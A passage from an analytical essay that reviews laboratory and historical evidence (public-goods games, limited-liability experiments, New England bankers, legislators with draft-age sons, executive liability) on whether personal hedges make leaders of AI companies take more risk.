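Rich players gave more units on average than poor players, 37.6 compared with 31.8. But before the game, participants had said that a fair contribution would be 42.7 percent of a rich player's wealth and 40.3 percent of a poor player's. If two rich and two poor players had paid those shares, they would have raised 167 units, enough for the shared solution. The actual average contributions would have raised only 139. Poor players came very close to their fair share, so nearly all of the shortfall came from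 the rich.

Even so, 1,151 of the 1,876 groups, or 61 percent, reached the shared solution. In four-fifths of these successful groups, at least one player had also bought private protection, which turned out to be unnecessary. That waste, along with the groups that failed, brought the average group total down to 86 units. It would have been 160 if everyone had bought private protection. Much of the loss therefore came from poor coordination, with some players backing the shared solution while others backed private protection.

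Malthouse and colleagues also varied how players became rich. In some groups the money went to the best performers in a test of effort, and in others to the winners of a lottery. In the rest, players knew only that one of these two methods had been used. Rich players bought private protection at almost the same rate in all three cases, between 61.6 and 62.7 percent. If the same holds outside the laboratory, whether founders feel they earned their fortune makes little difference to whether they buy private protection.

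Private protection was always available in the game, so the results cannot show how many groups would have succeeded without it. The rich gave a smaller share of their money, but this does not prove that private protection reduced their contributions. Malthouse and colleagues cite earlier experiments, mostly about shared solutions alone, in which people with more money also gave a smaller proportion of it to the common pot. The Dutch experiment is better evidence on cause because it removed the private option and then restored it. The larger study shows that richer people's preference for private protection is not limited to one country.

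Each extra unit a group contributed in the first round was associated with 11 percent higher odds of reaching the shared solution, although groups that start well may differ from other groups in other ways. Groups with more members who matched what others gave also did better. The gap between rich and poor players' contributions was widest in the first four rounds, so rich players held back most when giving more might have encouraged the others to contribute.

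### Giving up the exit

If private protection weakens shared protection, players might be better off without the choice. Gross and colleagues tested a version of this by letting groups vote on whether to hand their decision to an outsider, a role played by 61 additional participants. In the unequal groups, 51 percent of the poorer players voted to do so, compared with 37 percent of the richer ones, and players who had earned more were less likely to vote for it. Groups handed over the decision only 30 percent of the time. Richer and poorer players both seem to have understood their interests, because the outsiders favoured shared solutions and would have moved money from the richer players to the poorer ones.

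Gross and Böhm (2020) found a more hopeful result with a different kind of vote, in which groups could abolish private solutions. According to Malthouse and colleagues' summary of the experiment, groups were often willing to do so, and abolition increased support for the shared solution and reduced inequality. The results may differ partly because players who abolish private protection keep a say in what the group does next, which they would lose by handing over the decision.

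Both votes help show whether hedged people would accept rules that tie their safety to everyone else's. The 37 percent figure suggests that a minority would, even against their own financial interest. But everyone in the players' groups had a vote, whereas the public has no vote on an AI leader's shelter. Abolishing shelters would also be impractical.

### How far a dam resembles an AI laboratory

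In all of these games, players decide whether to pay for protection against a flood they did not cause. An AI leader can both neglect protection and create the danger. Cutting the budget for safety research is like refusing to pay for the village dam, so the games are some guide to that decision. They may be a weaker guide to releasing a dangerous system, which is more like causing the flood, because people who would leave a stranger unprotected might still refuse to put one at risk.

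Players in the games also paid for private and shared protection from the same budget. A rich player who spent 60 units on private protection had only 60 left for the group. A billionaire can buy a bunker and still have plenty of money for safety research, though the bunker could weaken the billionaire's motive to fund it. Because the games combine the effects on budget and motive, they probably exaggerate how much a shelter would reduce a billionaire's spending on prevention.

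Private protection in the games also works perfectly and covers the only possible disaster. In the earlier model, a hedge matters most under these conditions. The richer players' lack of interest in the common dam is therefore weak evidence of how a leader who fears extinction would act.

Some evidence also suggests that people pay less attention to the size of a loss than the models assume. Hasson, Löfgren and Visser (2010) varied the size of the disaster in a game about climate change, and found no significant difference in how much players paid towards preventing it. If people respond so little to the size of a loss, a hedge that reduces it might not make them less careful. But the players in that game chose only once, and each had far less influence over the outcome than the head of a leading AI company has over the risk from AI.

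### When other people share the loss

Unlike a private dam, limited liability passes losses on to others. *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking* (Füllbrunn and Neugebauer, 2013) tested its effect with 112 students in Magdeburg. In each round, a student could spend up to 50 cents to avoid a loss of one euro. Each cent cut the chance of the loss by two percentage points, so spending 50 cents removed it.

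When students bore their own losses, each cent they spent saved them an average of two cents, so a self-interested student should have spent all 50. When groups of four split every loss equally, each cent saved the student who spent it an average of only half a cent, so a self-interested student should have spent nothing. On average, students spent 88 percent of the maximum when they bore their own losses and 57 percent when the group shared them. Sharing losses made students less careful, but the gap was 31 percentage points rather than the 100 predicted for self-interested students.

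Students who had just caused a loss to their group spent more on care in the next round, although this did not pay. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer interpret this as a sense of responsibility. But students also spent less after seeing losses caused by others, and care declined steadily. Over the ten rounds, the share of students who spent nothing rose from 10 percent to almost a third, while the share who spent the full amount fell from 33 to 11 percent.

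So the first few rounds alone would have been too reassuring. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer point to a similar delay in Grossman's 1992 study of American savings banks, in which newly insured banks at first took less risk than uninsured ones and took more only after about five years. An AI company might likewise be careful for several years and then relax, particularly if it sees rivals cutting corners without being punished. The comparison is loose, though, because the students were insuring one another, so a careless student made the others feel exploited, whereas the public cannot pass the losses from its own accidents on to an AI company.

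In another German experiment, the injured person had no part in the decision. Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, asked students to play a company that might harm an outsider. The company started with 40 units and faced a 5 percent chance of an accident in each of five periods. It could pay one unit per period, worth about 17 cents, to cut the chance to 1 percent. An accident wiped out the savings, either 30 or 50 units, of another student in the room.

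With no liability, the company had no financial reason to prevent an accident, but students still paid for the precaution half of the time. They paid 66 percent of the time under strict liability and 70 percent under a negligence rule, which excused a company that had taken the precaution. Students clearly took the precaution more often under both rules than with no liability, but the difference between the two rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

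Liability therefore increased care by 16 to 20 percentage points, whereas selfish players would have gone from 0 to 100 percent. The students were more careful than selfish players when they owed nothing and less careful when they owed a lot. Half of the time, they gave up one unit to save a stranger an average of 1.2 or 2 units. To do that by calculation alone, someone would have to value the stranger's money at least half as much as their own. In the earlier model, a shelter had almost no effect on even a leader who valued other people's losses at only a thousandth of their own.

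If people are less generous when generosity costs more, that comparison makes AI leaders look better than it should. Acting decently in the experiment cost 17 cents, while an AI leader might have to give up billions or lose a race. The design may also have encouraged sympathy, because students chose before learning whether they would be the company or the victim, whereas executives already know their role.

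Angelova and colleagues also found that the company took as much care when it could not pay for all of the harm as when it could. Theory predicted no difference between these two cases, so the result is not evidence against Shavell's judgment-proof problem, the argument that companies with too little to lose spend too little on safety. Under strict liability, the precaution was worth its price to any company with more than 25 units. When the victim lost 50 units, the company that could not pay in full still had between 35 and 40, enough to cover at least 70 percent of the damage.

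The experiment suggests that a small shortfall in what a company can pay makes no difference, but it didn't test a large one. A proper test would have given the company 20 units or less against a loss of 50. The AI company in the earlier example had $20 billion against $200 billion of harm, so it could pay only a tenth.

### Do protected people become too optimistic?

The experiments so far have treated risk-taking as a matter of incentives. But people also like to think well of themselves, which is harder when they put others at risk. One way to keep a good opinion of themselves is to believe that the risk is small. Psychologists and economists call such convenient beliefs "motivated".

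The difference matters for AI. A leader who knowingly risks other people's lives might respond to higher damages or the threat of prison. But someone who sincerely believes the system is safe may expect never to pay the damages, and will honestly reassure regulators and staff.

Two research teams in Berlin, which shared one member, looked for motivated beliefs and reached opposite conclusions. Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa (2019), in *Heads We Both Win, Tails Only You Lose*, showed 130 participants the price history of six unnamed German shares. Participants estimated the chance that each share would be worth less after two years, then decided how much of €10 to invest in it. They invested their own money in some of the shares, but for the others half of them acted as "bankers", who invested a client's €10, took half of any profit and bore none of any loss.

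The bankers invested about 33 percentage points more of the money than people investing their own. Yet they estimated the probability of a loss to be only 1.1 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa concluded that investors knowingly take advantage of limited liability.

Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2021), in *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability*, used a more abstract task. Participants saw a grid of 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds, too briefly to count them. If there were more red dots than blue, an investment would succeed and earn 75 percent. Otherwise, the whole stake would be lost. Participants estimated the chance of success and decided how much of €8 to invest.

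Investors bore the whole loss in some rounds and only a quarter of it in others, where the rest fell on another participant who could never gain from the investment. With that protection, investors staked about 12 percentage points more of their money. They also rated the chance of success about 4 points higher, even though the grids contained the same numbers of red dots.

Bosch-Rosa and colleagues used the number of red dots to estimate how much of the extra investment came from optimism. More red dots made people more confident for reasons unrelated to liability, and each extra point of confidence added about 1.1 points to investment. Limited liability raised confidence by 3.7 points, so optimism should have added about 4.1 points of investment. The other 8 points came directly from the better terms that limited liability offered.

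Optimism therefore accounted for 31 to 34 percent of the increase, depending on which personal characteristics the calculation controlled for. The abstract gives the share as "more than one third," as does the abstract of the version published in 2025, *Risk Taking Under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard*, but "about a third" describes the 2021 figures more fairly. The calculation also assumes that confidence affects investment equally whether it comes from red dots or from feelings of guilt.

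### Why the two experiments disagree

The results of the share-price and dot experiments conflict less than their conclusions do. Given the statistical uncertainty in the share-price experiment, the bankers' true shift could plausibly have been from 4.5 points more optimistic to 2.3 points more pessimistic. That range includes the 4-point shift in the dot experiment.

Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa considered whether their experiment was too small and judged it very unlikely that they had missed an effect. Their appendix supports this for large effects. If limited liability had changed beliefs by 10 points, a result as weak as theirs would have occurred only about 6 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a change of 5 points. Their experiment is therefore good evidence against a large bias but poor evidence against one of the size that the other team found.

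The designs also differed in ways that could have changed how people behaved:

| | Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa | Bosch-Rosa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Investors with limited liability | 65 | 143 |
| Investor's share of a loss | None | A quarter |
| Other person's share of a profit | Half | None |
| When investors gave their estimate | Before the investment screen | On the same screen as the investment |
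| Evidence compared | Same shares, judged by different people | Same number of dots, judged by the same person |
| Extra investment | 33 points | About 12 points |
| Extra optimism | 1.1 points, possibly zero | About 4 points |

The most important difference may be whether the other person shared in any profit. A banker could truthfully tell themselves that they were trying to make the client money. The investor in the dot experiment could only hurt the other person, so they needed an excuse more. This explanation fits the idea of motivated beliefs, but nobody has tested it by changing only that feature.

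The order of the questions may also matter. Participants who entered their estimate and their investment on one screen could have chosen a large investment first and then named a probability that made it look reasonable. In that case, their stated optimism would partly justify the investment rather than cause it. Bankers in the share-price experiment had to commit to an estimate before they reached the investment screen, although they already knew they would not bear the loss.

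Comparing people with themselves also makes small changes easier to detect. Some people are generally optimistic, which adds noise when an experiment compares the bankers' estimates with other participants'. In the dot experiment, each investor judged equivalent grids with and without protection, so differences in temperament cancelled out.

Ahrens and Bosch-Rosa have since moved closer to the other view. *Risk-Taking under Limited Liability and Moral Hazard* (Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann, 2023) reports that the pair later found motivated beliefs among participants who cared about other people's welfare. That makes sense, since someone who doesn't care about the victim needs no excuse for taking risks. Caring about others is therefore not a complete safeguard. A caring leader could respond to the prospect of harming people by taking less risk, or by coming to believe that the danger is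 smaller.

On balance, the evidence so far suggests a small bias that appears in some conditions. This conclusion relies heavily on one experiment and on overlapping research teams, so an independent replication would be very useful.

### Optimism comes from having victims

Bosch-Rosa and colleagues also tested protection that passed no losses to anyone else, and the results change what their finding means for private hedges. In some sessions, investors again bore only a quarter of any loss, but nobody else bore the rest. They invested 10.8 points more than with no protection, and their beliefs hardly changed. When another participant bore the rest, investors in the same sessions invested 15.3 points more and were 4.5 points more optimistic.

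So investors took the most risk when they could hurt someone, but not out of malice. In a separate task, the researchers told them the exact chance of success, which left no room for self-deception, and investors then invested less if someone else could lose. Bosch-Rosa and colleagues conclude that people do not notice their own bias, so they trust their inflated estimates and act on them.

In these results, protection alone made people invest more but didn't make them more optimistic. They became more optimistic only when someone else could be harmed. AI leaders put other people at risk whether or not they have a hedge, so even a leader with no bunker, no insurance and a fortune tied up in the company could want to believe that the company isn't endangering anyone. The motivated optimism found in Berlin is therefore more a reason to distrust AI leaders' risk estimates in general than to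 worry about their shelters.

To test whether a hedge adds to the optimism, researchers would need to put a victim at risk in every condition and vary only the investor's own share of the loss, which none of these experiments did. In the dot experiment, investors with full liability had no victim, so moving to limited liability both reduced the investor's share of the loss and introduced a victim. A hedge might increase the optimism, since gambling with others' safety seems more shameful for someone who is protected, or it might make no difference.

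The bias seems to arise only when the outcome is uncertain. When 280 of the 400 dots were red and success was obvious, investors gave almost the same estimate with a victim (91 percent) as without one (89 percent). When 210 or 215 were red, the estimate was about 8 points higher with a victim, though some other nearly even grids showed little or no difference. Nobody can directly measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about it, so a leader who wants a low estimate can find a respectable source for one.

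Participants who could earn up to €6 for accurate estimates were no less biased than the rest. The researchers also tested spreading the loss over all the potential victims in the room, usually about ten people, so that each lost only a little. They expected investors to feel less responsible, and therefore to invest more and have less need of an excuse, but they detected no difference in either investment or beliefs. This test involved far fewer people than an AI disaster could hurt.

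### From students to executives

Student experiments are good at showing that an effect exists and what triggers it, but much worse at showing how large it would be among executives. The low stakes could bias estimates of its size in either direction. Students give up almost nothing by showing restraint, so executives with billions to gain might show less. But students also choose anonymously and go home an hour or two later, while executives might show more restraint because they could face disgrace or prison.

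Another problem is that most of the results above describe a typical participant, whereas frontier AI developers have only a handful of leaders. Gross and colleagues found that a richer player's generosity towards strangers helped to predict whether the poorer players were safe. If leaders differ as much as students do, one chief executive's character could matter more than the average effect of hedging. Competition to run such companies might also select people who are unusually comfortable with risk or confident in their own judgment. Malthouse and colleagues defend the use of students by noting that they behaved much like more representative samples in comparable studies, but those samples represent the general public rather than billionaires. Studies of bankers and legislators are more informative here because they follow people who already hold power.

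Hardly any of the experiments involved a tail risk, either. In the Berlin studies, a bad outcome was often about as likely as a good one. The Jena experiment came closest to a rare disaster, with students playing the company facing a 5 percent chance of an accident in each period, but the worst accident cost the victim about €8. Overestimating a 50 percent chance of success by 4 points is a modest error, but the same error would make a 5 percent chance of catastrophe look like 1 percent. The data do not show whether the bias would stay that large for small risks, shrink in proportion to the risk, or not arise because people treat very small chances as zero with or without protection.

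Participants also didn't have to guess how well their protection would work. They knew from the rules that a private dam would hold, or that they would bear exactly a quarter of a loss. AI leaders have to judge this for themselves. None of these experiments let participants overestimate their protection, the mistake that caused most of the extra risk in the earlier shelter example.

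## Bankers, legislators and executives whose personal exposure changed

Students in laboratory experiments risk a few euros that the researcher gave them. To study people who risk their own fortunes or families, economists look for natural experiments, which are events such as a new law or the birth of a son that change what some people stand to lose and leave otherwise similar people unaffected. Two of these studies, one of bankers whose money was at risk and one of politicians whose sons could be sent to war, come closer than most to the question about AI leaders.

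### Bankers with rich wives

In the 1870s, shareholders in national banks had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who owned shares with a face value of $10,000 could lose that sum and owe up to another $10,000. Among New England bank presidents, about 100 whose holdings are known owned an average of 20 percent of their banks.

The date of a bank president's wedding determined whether creditors could also take his wife's money. Under the old common law, a wife's cash and other movable property became her husband's, and his creditors could seize it. Between 1844 and 1862, the six New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property, but only for couples who married afterwards. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran compared bank presidents who had married before the change with those who had married after it, within the same state and year. The detailed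 figures below come from their 2018 working paper.

Elijah Drew's case shows how the protection could work. He founded the Eleventh Ward Bank in Boston in 1872 and held about $45,000 of its shares. His second wife, Hannah, whom he married after the Massachusetts law passed, inherited $250,000 in 1873. Drew lent against land speculation in Texas and paid dividends when the bank examiner told him not to. He also resold risky loans with the bank's guarantee attached, which earned a small margin but left the bank with a tail risk. The bank collapsed in 1877, and regulators recovered none of the $140,000 he owed. Hannah had promised to support the bank to save her husband's good name, but she changed her mind when she saw the size of the losses.

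Her inheritance was a private hedge, since it softened the consequences for Drew but did nothing for his depositors. But some protected bankers took risks that succeeded. Edwin McNeil of Litchfield, Connecticut, broke regulations by lending mostly to one local railway, which did well.

Across several hundred banks, protected presidents took more risk. A typical bank held $134 of loans and securities for every $100 of capital, and a bank with a protected president held almost $10 more, funded mainly by deposits. Estimates that adjusted for the president's age and his age at first marriage ranged from about $7 to $10.50. When Koudijs and colleagues looked at banks that changed presidents, the difference was only $4.50 and less certain, partly because there were just 142 such changes.

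Protected presidents had no more overdue loans than other presidents before the crash, but they were slower to write them off. Writing off a bad loan usually meant cutting the dividend, while renewing it hid the problem and risked a bigger loss later. Protected presidents also made more loans that broke the rules, such as loans above the limit for a single borrower.

The extra risk led to larger losses after the financial panic of 1873, which began a depression that lasted until 1878. By 1877, banks with protected presidents had lost an extra 5 percent of their 1873 capital compared with other banks, and their deposits had fallen by an extra 13 percent. By the end of the decade, their lending had shrunk by 8 percent more than other banks' had. Their higher borrowing before the panic explains only about a tenth of this damage. Most of the rest probably came from the loans they chose and how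 they handled the crisis, which a regulator who watched only the balance sheet would have missed.

The effects were largest where the law had reduced a banker's liability most, usually because his wife was rich. This makes a general difference between older and younger men a less likely explanation. Bold men also don't seem to have delayed their weddings to get the protection, since marriages did not cluster just after the laws passed. Still, 45 percent of the protected presidents had remarried after a wife's death, compared with 11 percent of the others. Although these men did not choose when their wives died, they chose whether to remarry and whom, so protection was not assigned entirely at random.

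The extra risk might have been worthwhile if it had led to useful investment. To check this, Koudijs and colleagues looked at which of about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the 1870 census used steam engines, an expensive new technology that usually required credit. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to have steam power, but it made no difference whether protected presidents controlled that capital. The test covers one technology in one year, so it can't rule out benefits elsewhere. Koudijs told Waikar (2018), in *Should Bankers Be Forced to Put Some Skin in the Game?*, that nobody knows the right amount of personal liability, and that too much might discourage healthy risks.

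### Legislators with sons

A shelter physically protects its owner and family, so votes on conscription are a closer comparison than bank loans. In *No Kin in the Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023) studied how members of the US Congress voted on the draft between 1917 and 1974, which covers both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They identified 140 votes with a clear pro-draft side and traced the families of 2,287 members, who had 5,737 children. Their main comparison uses 103 of those votes and the 1,427 members who had a child of draft age or close to it.

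Only sons could be drafted. A member with a 20-year-old daughter is at the same stage of life as one with a 20-year-old son, and neither chose the child's sex. Comparing members who had sons with childless members would have mixed the effect of the draft with the effects of age and parenthood. But having daughters might itself change a parent's politics, as a 2008 study by Ebonya Washington found. McGuirk and colleagues therefore compared members who had the same number of sons and the same number of daughters, but differed in which of their children happened to be of draft age.

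Legislators with draft-age sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, which had average support of 58 percent. The gap was almost the same when the researchers followed individual legislators over time, which rules out fixed differences in ideology as the explanation. The two groups voted alike on issues unrelated to the draft.

Even this may understate the effect, because some of the daughters had husbands who could be drafted. Another test avoids that problem by comparing members whose only son was just under or just over the maximum draft age. Those whose son had just become too old were 19 points more likely to support the draft. There was no difference at the same age cutoff among members with an only daughter.

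Members with sons may have opposed conscription to protect their own child, or because having a son at risk taught them what war does to families. A member who had learned that lesson would presumably still know it a year later. But support for conscription rose by about 13 points within a year of a member's youngest son passing the age limit. The year-by-year estimates are imprecise, but they fit the self-interest explanation much better.

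These effects are large for politics. By comparison, belonging to the president's party changed support for the draft by about 11 points. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every member had had a child at risk, 30 of the 88 votes with a pro-draft majority would have gone against the draft.

A man registered for the draft had only about a 0.2 percent chance of dying in battle, though he also risked injury and a disrupted career. A single vote in Congress rarely decides anything, so a member who opposed the draft reduced his son's risk of death by much less than 0.2 percentage points. A member who considered only the expected loss would have had little reason to oppose the draft for his son's sake. Perhaps these members could not bear to vote to send their own son, whatever the odds. If so, the earlier model of a selfish leader understates how much people respond to danger to someone they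 love, and a shelter with room for the children could change a leader's choices by more than the model predicts.

Having a son at risk made legislators more cautious about conscription, but not necessarily right. During the First World War, when the draft was popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. If the war was worth fighting, fear for their sons pushed them towards the wrong vote. An AI leader with no shelter could likewise refuse a risk that society ought to take, although, judging by the earlier models, AI leaders will more often take risks that society ought to refuse.

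### Making shareholders pay twice

The New England study compares bankers who all had double liability, some of whom had less to lose from it than others. Other researchers have tested the effect of double liability itself. It was the norm in American banking until the 1930s, but some states gave their own banks ordinary limited liability, so shareholders could owe a second payment on one side of a state border but not on the other.

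*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) used those borders to compare about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. Serious trouble, including closures, rescues by another bank and emergency fundraising, was 29 percent more common at banks with limited liability. Shareholders owed the second payment only after a bank had failed, so if double liability helped prevent trouble, it must have done so by changing how people behaved beforehand.

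Anderson, Barth and Choi reached a different conclusion in *Does Increased Shareholder Liability Always Reduce Bank Moral Hazard?*, which compares banks in New York, where state banks had double liability, with banks in New Jersey, where they did not. They found no significant difference in how much cash or capital the banks held as a cushion during the boom years from 1925 to 1929. If anything, banks with double liability held slightly less.

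Earlier work is just as divided. Aldunate and colleagues summarise studies by Esty, Grossman, Calomiris and Wilson, Mitchener, Goodspeed and Colvin, which give the following picture together with the two above:

| Study | Banks | Did limited liability go with more risk or failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Esty (1998) | 84 banks in three US states, early 20th century | Yes, returns were more volatile |
| Grossman (2001) | US states, 1892–1930 | More failures in normal times, fewer in crises |
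| Calomiris and Wilson (2004) | About 40 New York City banks, 1929–33 | No, assets were less volatile |
| Mitchener (2005) | US counties, 1929–33 | No significant link |
| Colvin (2018) | Small Dutch banks, 1920s | Negligible difference |
| Goodspeed (2019) | US banks before 1863 | Yes in the Panic of 1837, no clear difference in calm years |
| Aldunate and colleagues | About 4,200 US state banks, Great Depression | Yes, 29 percent more trouble |
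| Anderson and colleagues | New York and New Jersey, 1925–32 | No difference in cash or capital before the crash |

The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Aldunate and colleagues found that limited-liability banks had no more debt and no less cash than other banks in 1928, much as Anderson and colleagues did. The difference appeared only when banks began to fail. The risk may have been hidden in the quality of the loans, as it largely was in New England, or bankers may have started gambling after their first losses. Frightened depositors could also have brought down limited-liability banks that were no riskier than the rest, in which case the extra failures would be weak evidence of carelessness.

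Anderson and colleagues offer another reason why double liability might limit risk less than expected. It protects depositors, who then have less reason to check on their bank. During the Depression, limited-liability banks lost an extra 2.75 percent of their deposits every six months, even though they paid higher interest. The threat of withdrawals may have kept their managers about as careful as double liability would have. According to Central Banking's *Weaker shareholder liability need not mean more risk-taking, Riksbank paper finds*, Anna Grodecka and Antonis Kotidis studied Canada's phase-out of double liability after 1934 and also found that weaker liability need not mean more risk, because depositors held their banks to account.

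This offsetting pressure would be much weaker in AI. Worried depositors could quickly move their money to another bank, but most of the people who would suffer in an AI catastrophe have no stake in the developer to withdraw. Customers can cancel subscriptions and staff can resign, but they have other reasons to stay, and leaving does not make them safe. The null results from banking are therefore less reassuring about AI than they seem.

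Double liability also applied to shareholders who had no say in how the bank was run. The New England study concerns the person in charge, so it is a better guide to how a founder who controls an AI company might behave.

### Bankers who backed deals with their own money

American investment banks were once partnerships whose partners could lose everything they owned. From the 1970s, they became companies with limited liability. *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital* (Diao, Golubov and Pandes, 2026) examines the share and bond sales that these banks managed before and after the switch, and compares them with those of similar banks that had not switched.

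After the change, the banks took on younger technology companies and companies with more volatile shares, and the average credit rating of their bond clients fell by about one notch. Yet Diao and colleagues found no sign that the banks checked their clients less carefully. Preparations for share sales took as long as before, and no more of the clients did badly afterwards. The equivalent in an AI company would be a leader who launches more dangerous projects but keeps the safety team's budget the same, and outsiders could easily mistake the unchanged budget for caution.

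The banks chose when to switch, so Diao and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect. But banks usually switched to raise money for their trading business, which had little to do with the share and bond sales in the study. Banks that sold shares to the public without changing their liability showed no such shift, so going public was probably not the cause.

Between 1919 and 1930, executives of a Dutch bank, the Nederlandsche Handel-Maatschappij, personally guaranteed part of many share and bond issues that the bank had promised to sell. If investors did not buy enough, the executives had to buy some of the rest. The guarantees rose in steps, so two deals of nearly equal size could expose the executives to quite different losses. The median issue had exactly enough buyers. Mulder and Koudijs (2024), in *Bankers’ Skin-in-the-game and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that raising an executive's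 guarantee by 8,000 guilders, about a year's basic pay for the bank's secretary, increased demand for the issue by 23 percentage points.

Strong demand does not prove that an issue was safe, since investors also rush to buy underpriced issues. The executives favoured slightly older firms when they had more at stake, but their effect on the firms' debts and reserves was too uncertain to interpret. In *Bankers' Skin-in-the-game and Bank Risk-taking*, the discussant Richardson accepted that the guarantees improved risk management only under certain definitions of "improve" and certain statistical assumptions, and recommended studying prices and returns.

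Peter Koudijs worked on the New England, Depression and Dutch studies, so these three favourable results are less independent than their different centuries and countries suggest.

### Pay that disappears with the company

Executives today are rarely liable for their company's debts, but many could lose pensions and deferred pay that it has promised them. If the company goes bankrupt, they have to claim that money alongside its other creditors. Economists call this pay "inside debt" because it gives an executive the same interest as a lender, who gains nothing if the company does very well and loses a lot if it collapses.

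Sundaram and Yermack (2007) found that chief executives with a lot of inside debt ran their companies more conservatively. Koudijs and colleagues describe a later study by Wei and Yermack of what happened when American companies first had to publish their chief executives' inside debt. Share prices fell and bond prices rose at companies where it turned out to be higher, evidently because investors expected those executives to be cautious. A 2016 study by Van Bekkum, cited by Aldunate and colleagues, found that banks took less risk when their managers held more inside debt. However, companies choose how to pay their leaders, and a cautious board may both hire a cautious executive and offer a large pension.

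Shares, by contrast, can rise without limit but can't fall below zero, so a leader paid in shares gains from a gamble's upside and bears only part of its downside. Before the 2008 crisis, banks whose managers owned more shares tended to do worse. But Calomiris and Carlson found that in the crisis of 1893, banks whose managers owned more shares were less likely to fail. Koudijs and colleagues suggest that the 1893 bankers were more careful because they owed a second payment on their shares if their banks failed, and because their banks had borrowed less.

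AI founders' shares do not require them to pay in more money if the company fails, so a catastrophe could wipe out their stake, but they would keep any money they had already taken out.

Koudijs and colleagues also conclude from their New England evidence that a banker with "an independent source of wealth" needs more exposure to losses than one without it. Whether creditors could reach a banker's wealth mattered more than its total, since protected presidents were, if anything, slightly poorer than the rest. In their theoretical model, however, a banker who is very rich compared with the bank has little to gain from gambling and plays safe with or without protection. That may not apply to AI leaders who want fame or power more than money.

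### Lawsuits, insurance and the fear of losing a job

Courts can also change what executives expect to lose. Bucourt (2026), in *Real Effects of Personal Liability*, studied a Canadian case that led directors and executives to believe they might have to pay for toxic pollution themselves. In provinces where the case made personal liability more likely, companies cut their toxic releases by 23 percent. Large companies invested in cleaner technology, while small ones reduced their operations. Shareholders paid for some of this, with returns 2.6 percent lower than expected.

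The Canadian result is directly relevant to how far AI leaders think they can insure themselves, because the case changed what executives thought they would owe. Pollution also harms outsiders, whereas a bad loan hurts depositors and investors who had agreed to deal with the bank. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) found a similar effect on harm to employees. After a 2009 Delaware ruling made executives who were not directors more accountable, workplace injuries fell at companies incorporated there, compared with similar workplaces owned by companies incorporated elsewhere.

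Making lawsuits harder seems to have the opposite effect. About half of American states have passed laws making it harder for shareholders to sue a company's directors. *How laws that prevent directors being sued …* (Hoffmann, Cheong and Zurbruegg, 2024) found that companies under these laws recalled fewer products. A recall resembles withdrawing a faulty AI model, since each costs money immediately and prevents harm that might never have happened.

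Directors' and officers' insurance could also make executives less worried about being sued over a bad deal. Lin, Officer and Zou (2011) found that Canadian companies with more of this cover tended to overpay for takeovers, and that their share prices did worse when they announced them. But a company might buy more cover because its leaders already like risky deals, and a takeover that wastes shareholders' money is very different from a public disaster.

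In theory, protection can improve decisions. Gregor and Michaeli (2024), in *How Directors’ Liability Protection Can Affect the Quality of Company Projects*, argue that a board works better when it is protected from liability if its members care strongly about their careers and reputations. This might apply to AI leaders, who care strongly about their reputations, although wanting to be known for winning the AI race would not make them careful.

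*Paying for Failure* (2025) reports that boards cut directors' pay after major environmental failures, and that environmental performance then improved. The cuts may have helped, but a company has many other reasons to improve after a scandal, and directors who cut their own pay were probably already taking the matter seriously.

The evidence on job security is mixed. Kecht and Schneider (2026), in *Bankers' Outside Options and Financial Risk*, measured how easily bankers could find work elsewhere by tracking hiring at other financial institutions linked to a bank's staff through coworkers. Good prospects elsewhere are a hedge against being sacked, and risky lending grew faster at banks whose staff had better prospects. A one-standard-deviation improvement in prospects, which is a fairly ordinary change, raised the growth of risky lending by 1.6 to 3 percentage points. This effect is small,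 at most 4 percent of a standard deviation of that growth rate.

Kang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Managerial Career Concerns and Corporate Environmental Policies*, found the reverse for pollution. Some American state courts adopted a doctrine that made it harder for executives to move to a rival company, so they had more to lose if they were fired. Yet their companies released more toxic chemicals, especially where the chief executive was in real danger of dismissal. The companies' financial performance also improved.

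Both results make sense because employers decide who is fired. Exposure to loss helps the public only if the leader loses when the public does. Banks dismiss people for loans that lose the bank money, so fear of dismissal discourages bad loans. Pollution mostly hurts the neighbours, so an executive who fears the board may save the company money at the neighbours' expense. An AI leader whose investors could remove them for falling behind would have a reason to hurry, and might act more safely with a more secure job.

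### How much of this carries over to AI

Most of these people had seen others suffer the losses they faced. About 40 percent of the Dutch bank's issues fell at least 10 percent short of their target. New England's national banks wrote off an eighth of their loans in the depression of the 1870s, and regulators demanded $6.8 million in second payments from American bank shareholders during that decade. A banker could judge roughly how likely ruin was and what it would cost, and depositors and investors could price that risk.

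No AI leader has seen an AI catastrophe, so leaders have no track record from which to judge the risk, and their estimates can differ widely. If a leader thinks the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is already almost zero, and a hedge can barely reduce it. The banking and pollution studies are therefore better evidence about familiar harms from AI, such as faulty products and data leaks, than about tail risks. For an AI catastrophe, they apply mainly to leaders who take the danger seriously, including some of those who warn about it in public.

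This objection applies less to the conscription study than to the others, because legislators responded to a small chance of a terrible loss. But war was also familiar. Members of Congress could read the casualty lists, and two of them lost sons in the world wars while serving or soon after. A leader would have to imagine an AI disaster without such records, and people may respond much less to a danger they can only imagine.

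Having a draft-age son changed roughly one vote in ten, and protection from creditors raised a bank's lending by about 7 percent relative to its capital. Most legislators and bankers seem to have acted much as they would have anyway. If private hedges had a similar effect on AI leaders, a shelter would occasionally change a close decision but would seldom make a careful person reckless. However, a reckless bank president could ruin one bank, while a single AI release might endanger everybody, so even an effect on one decision in ten could matter a great deal.

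## Companies that can escape damages through insolvency

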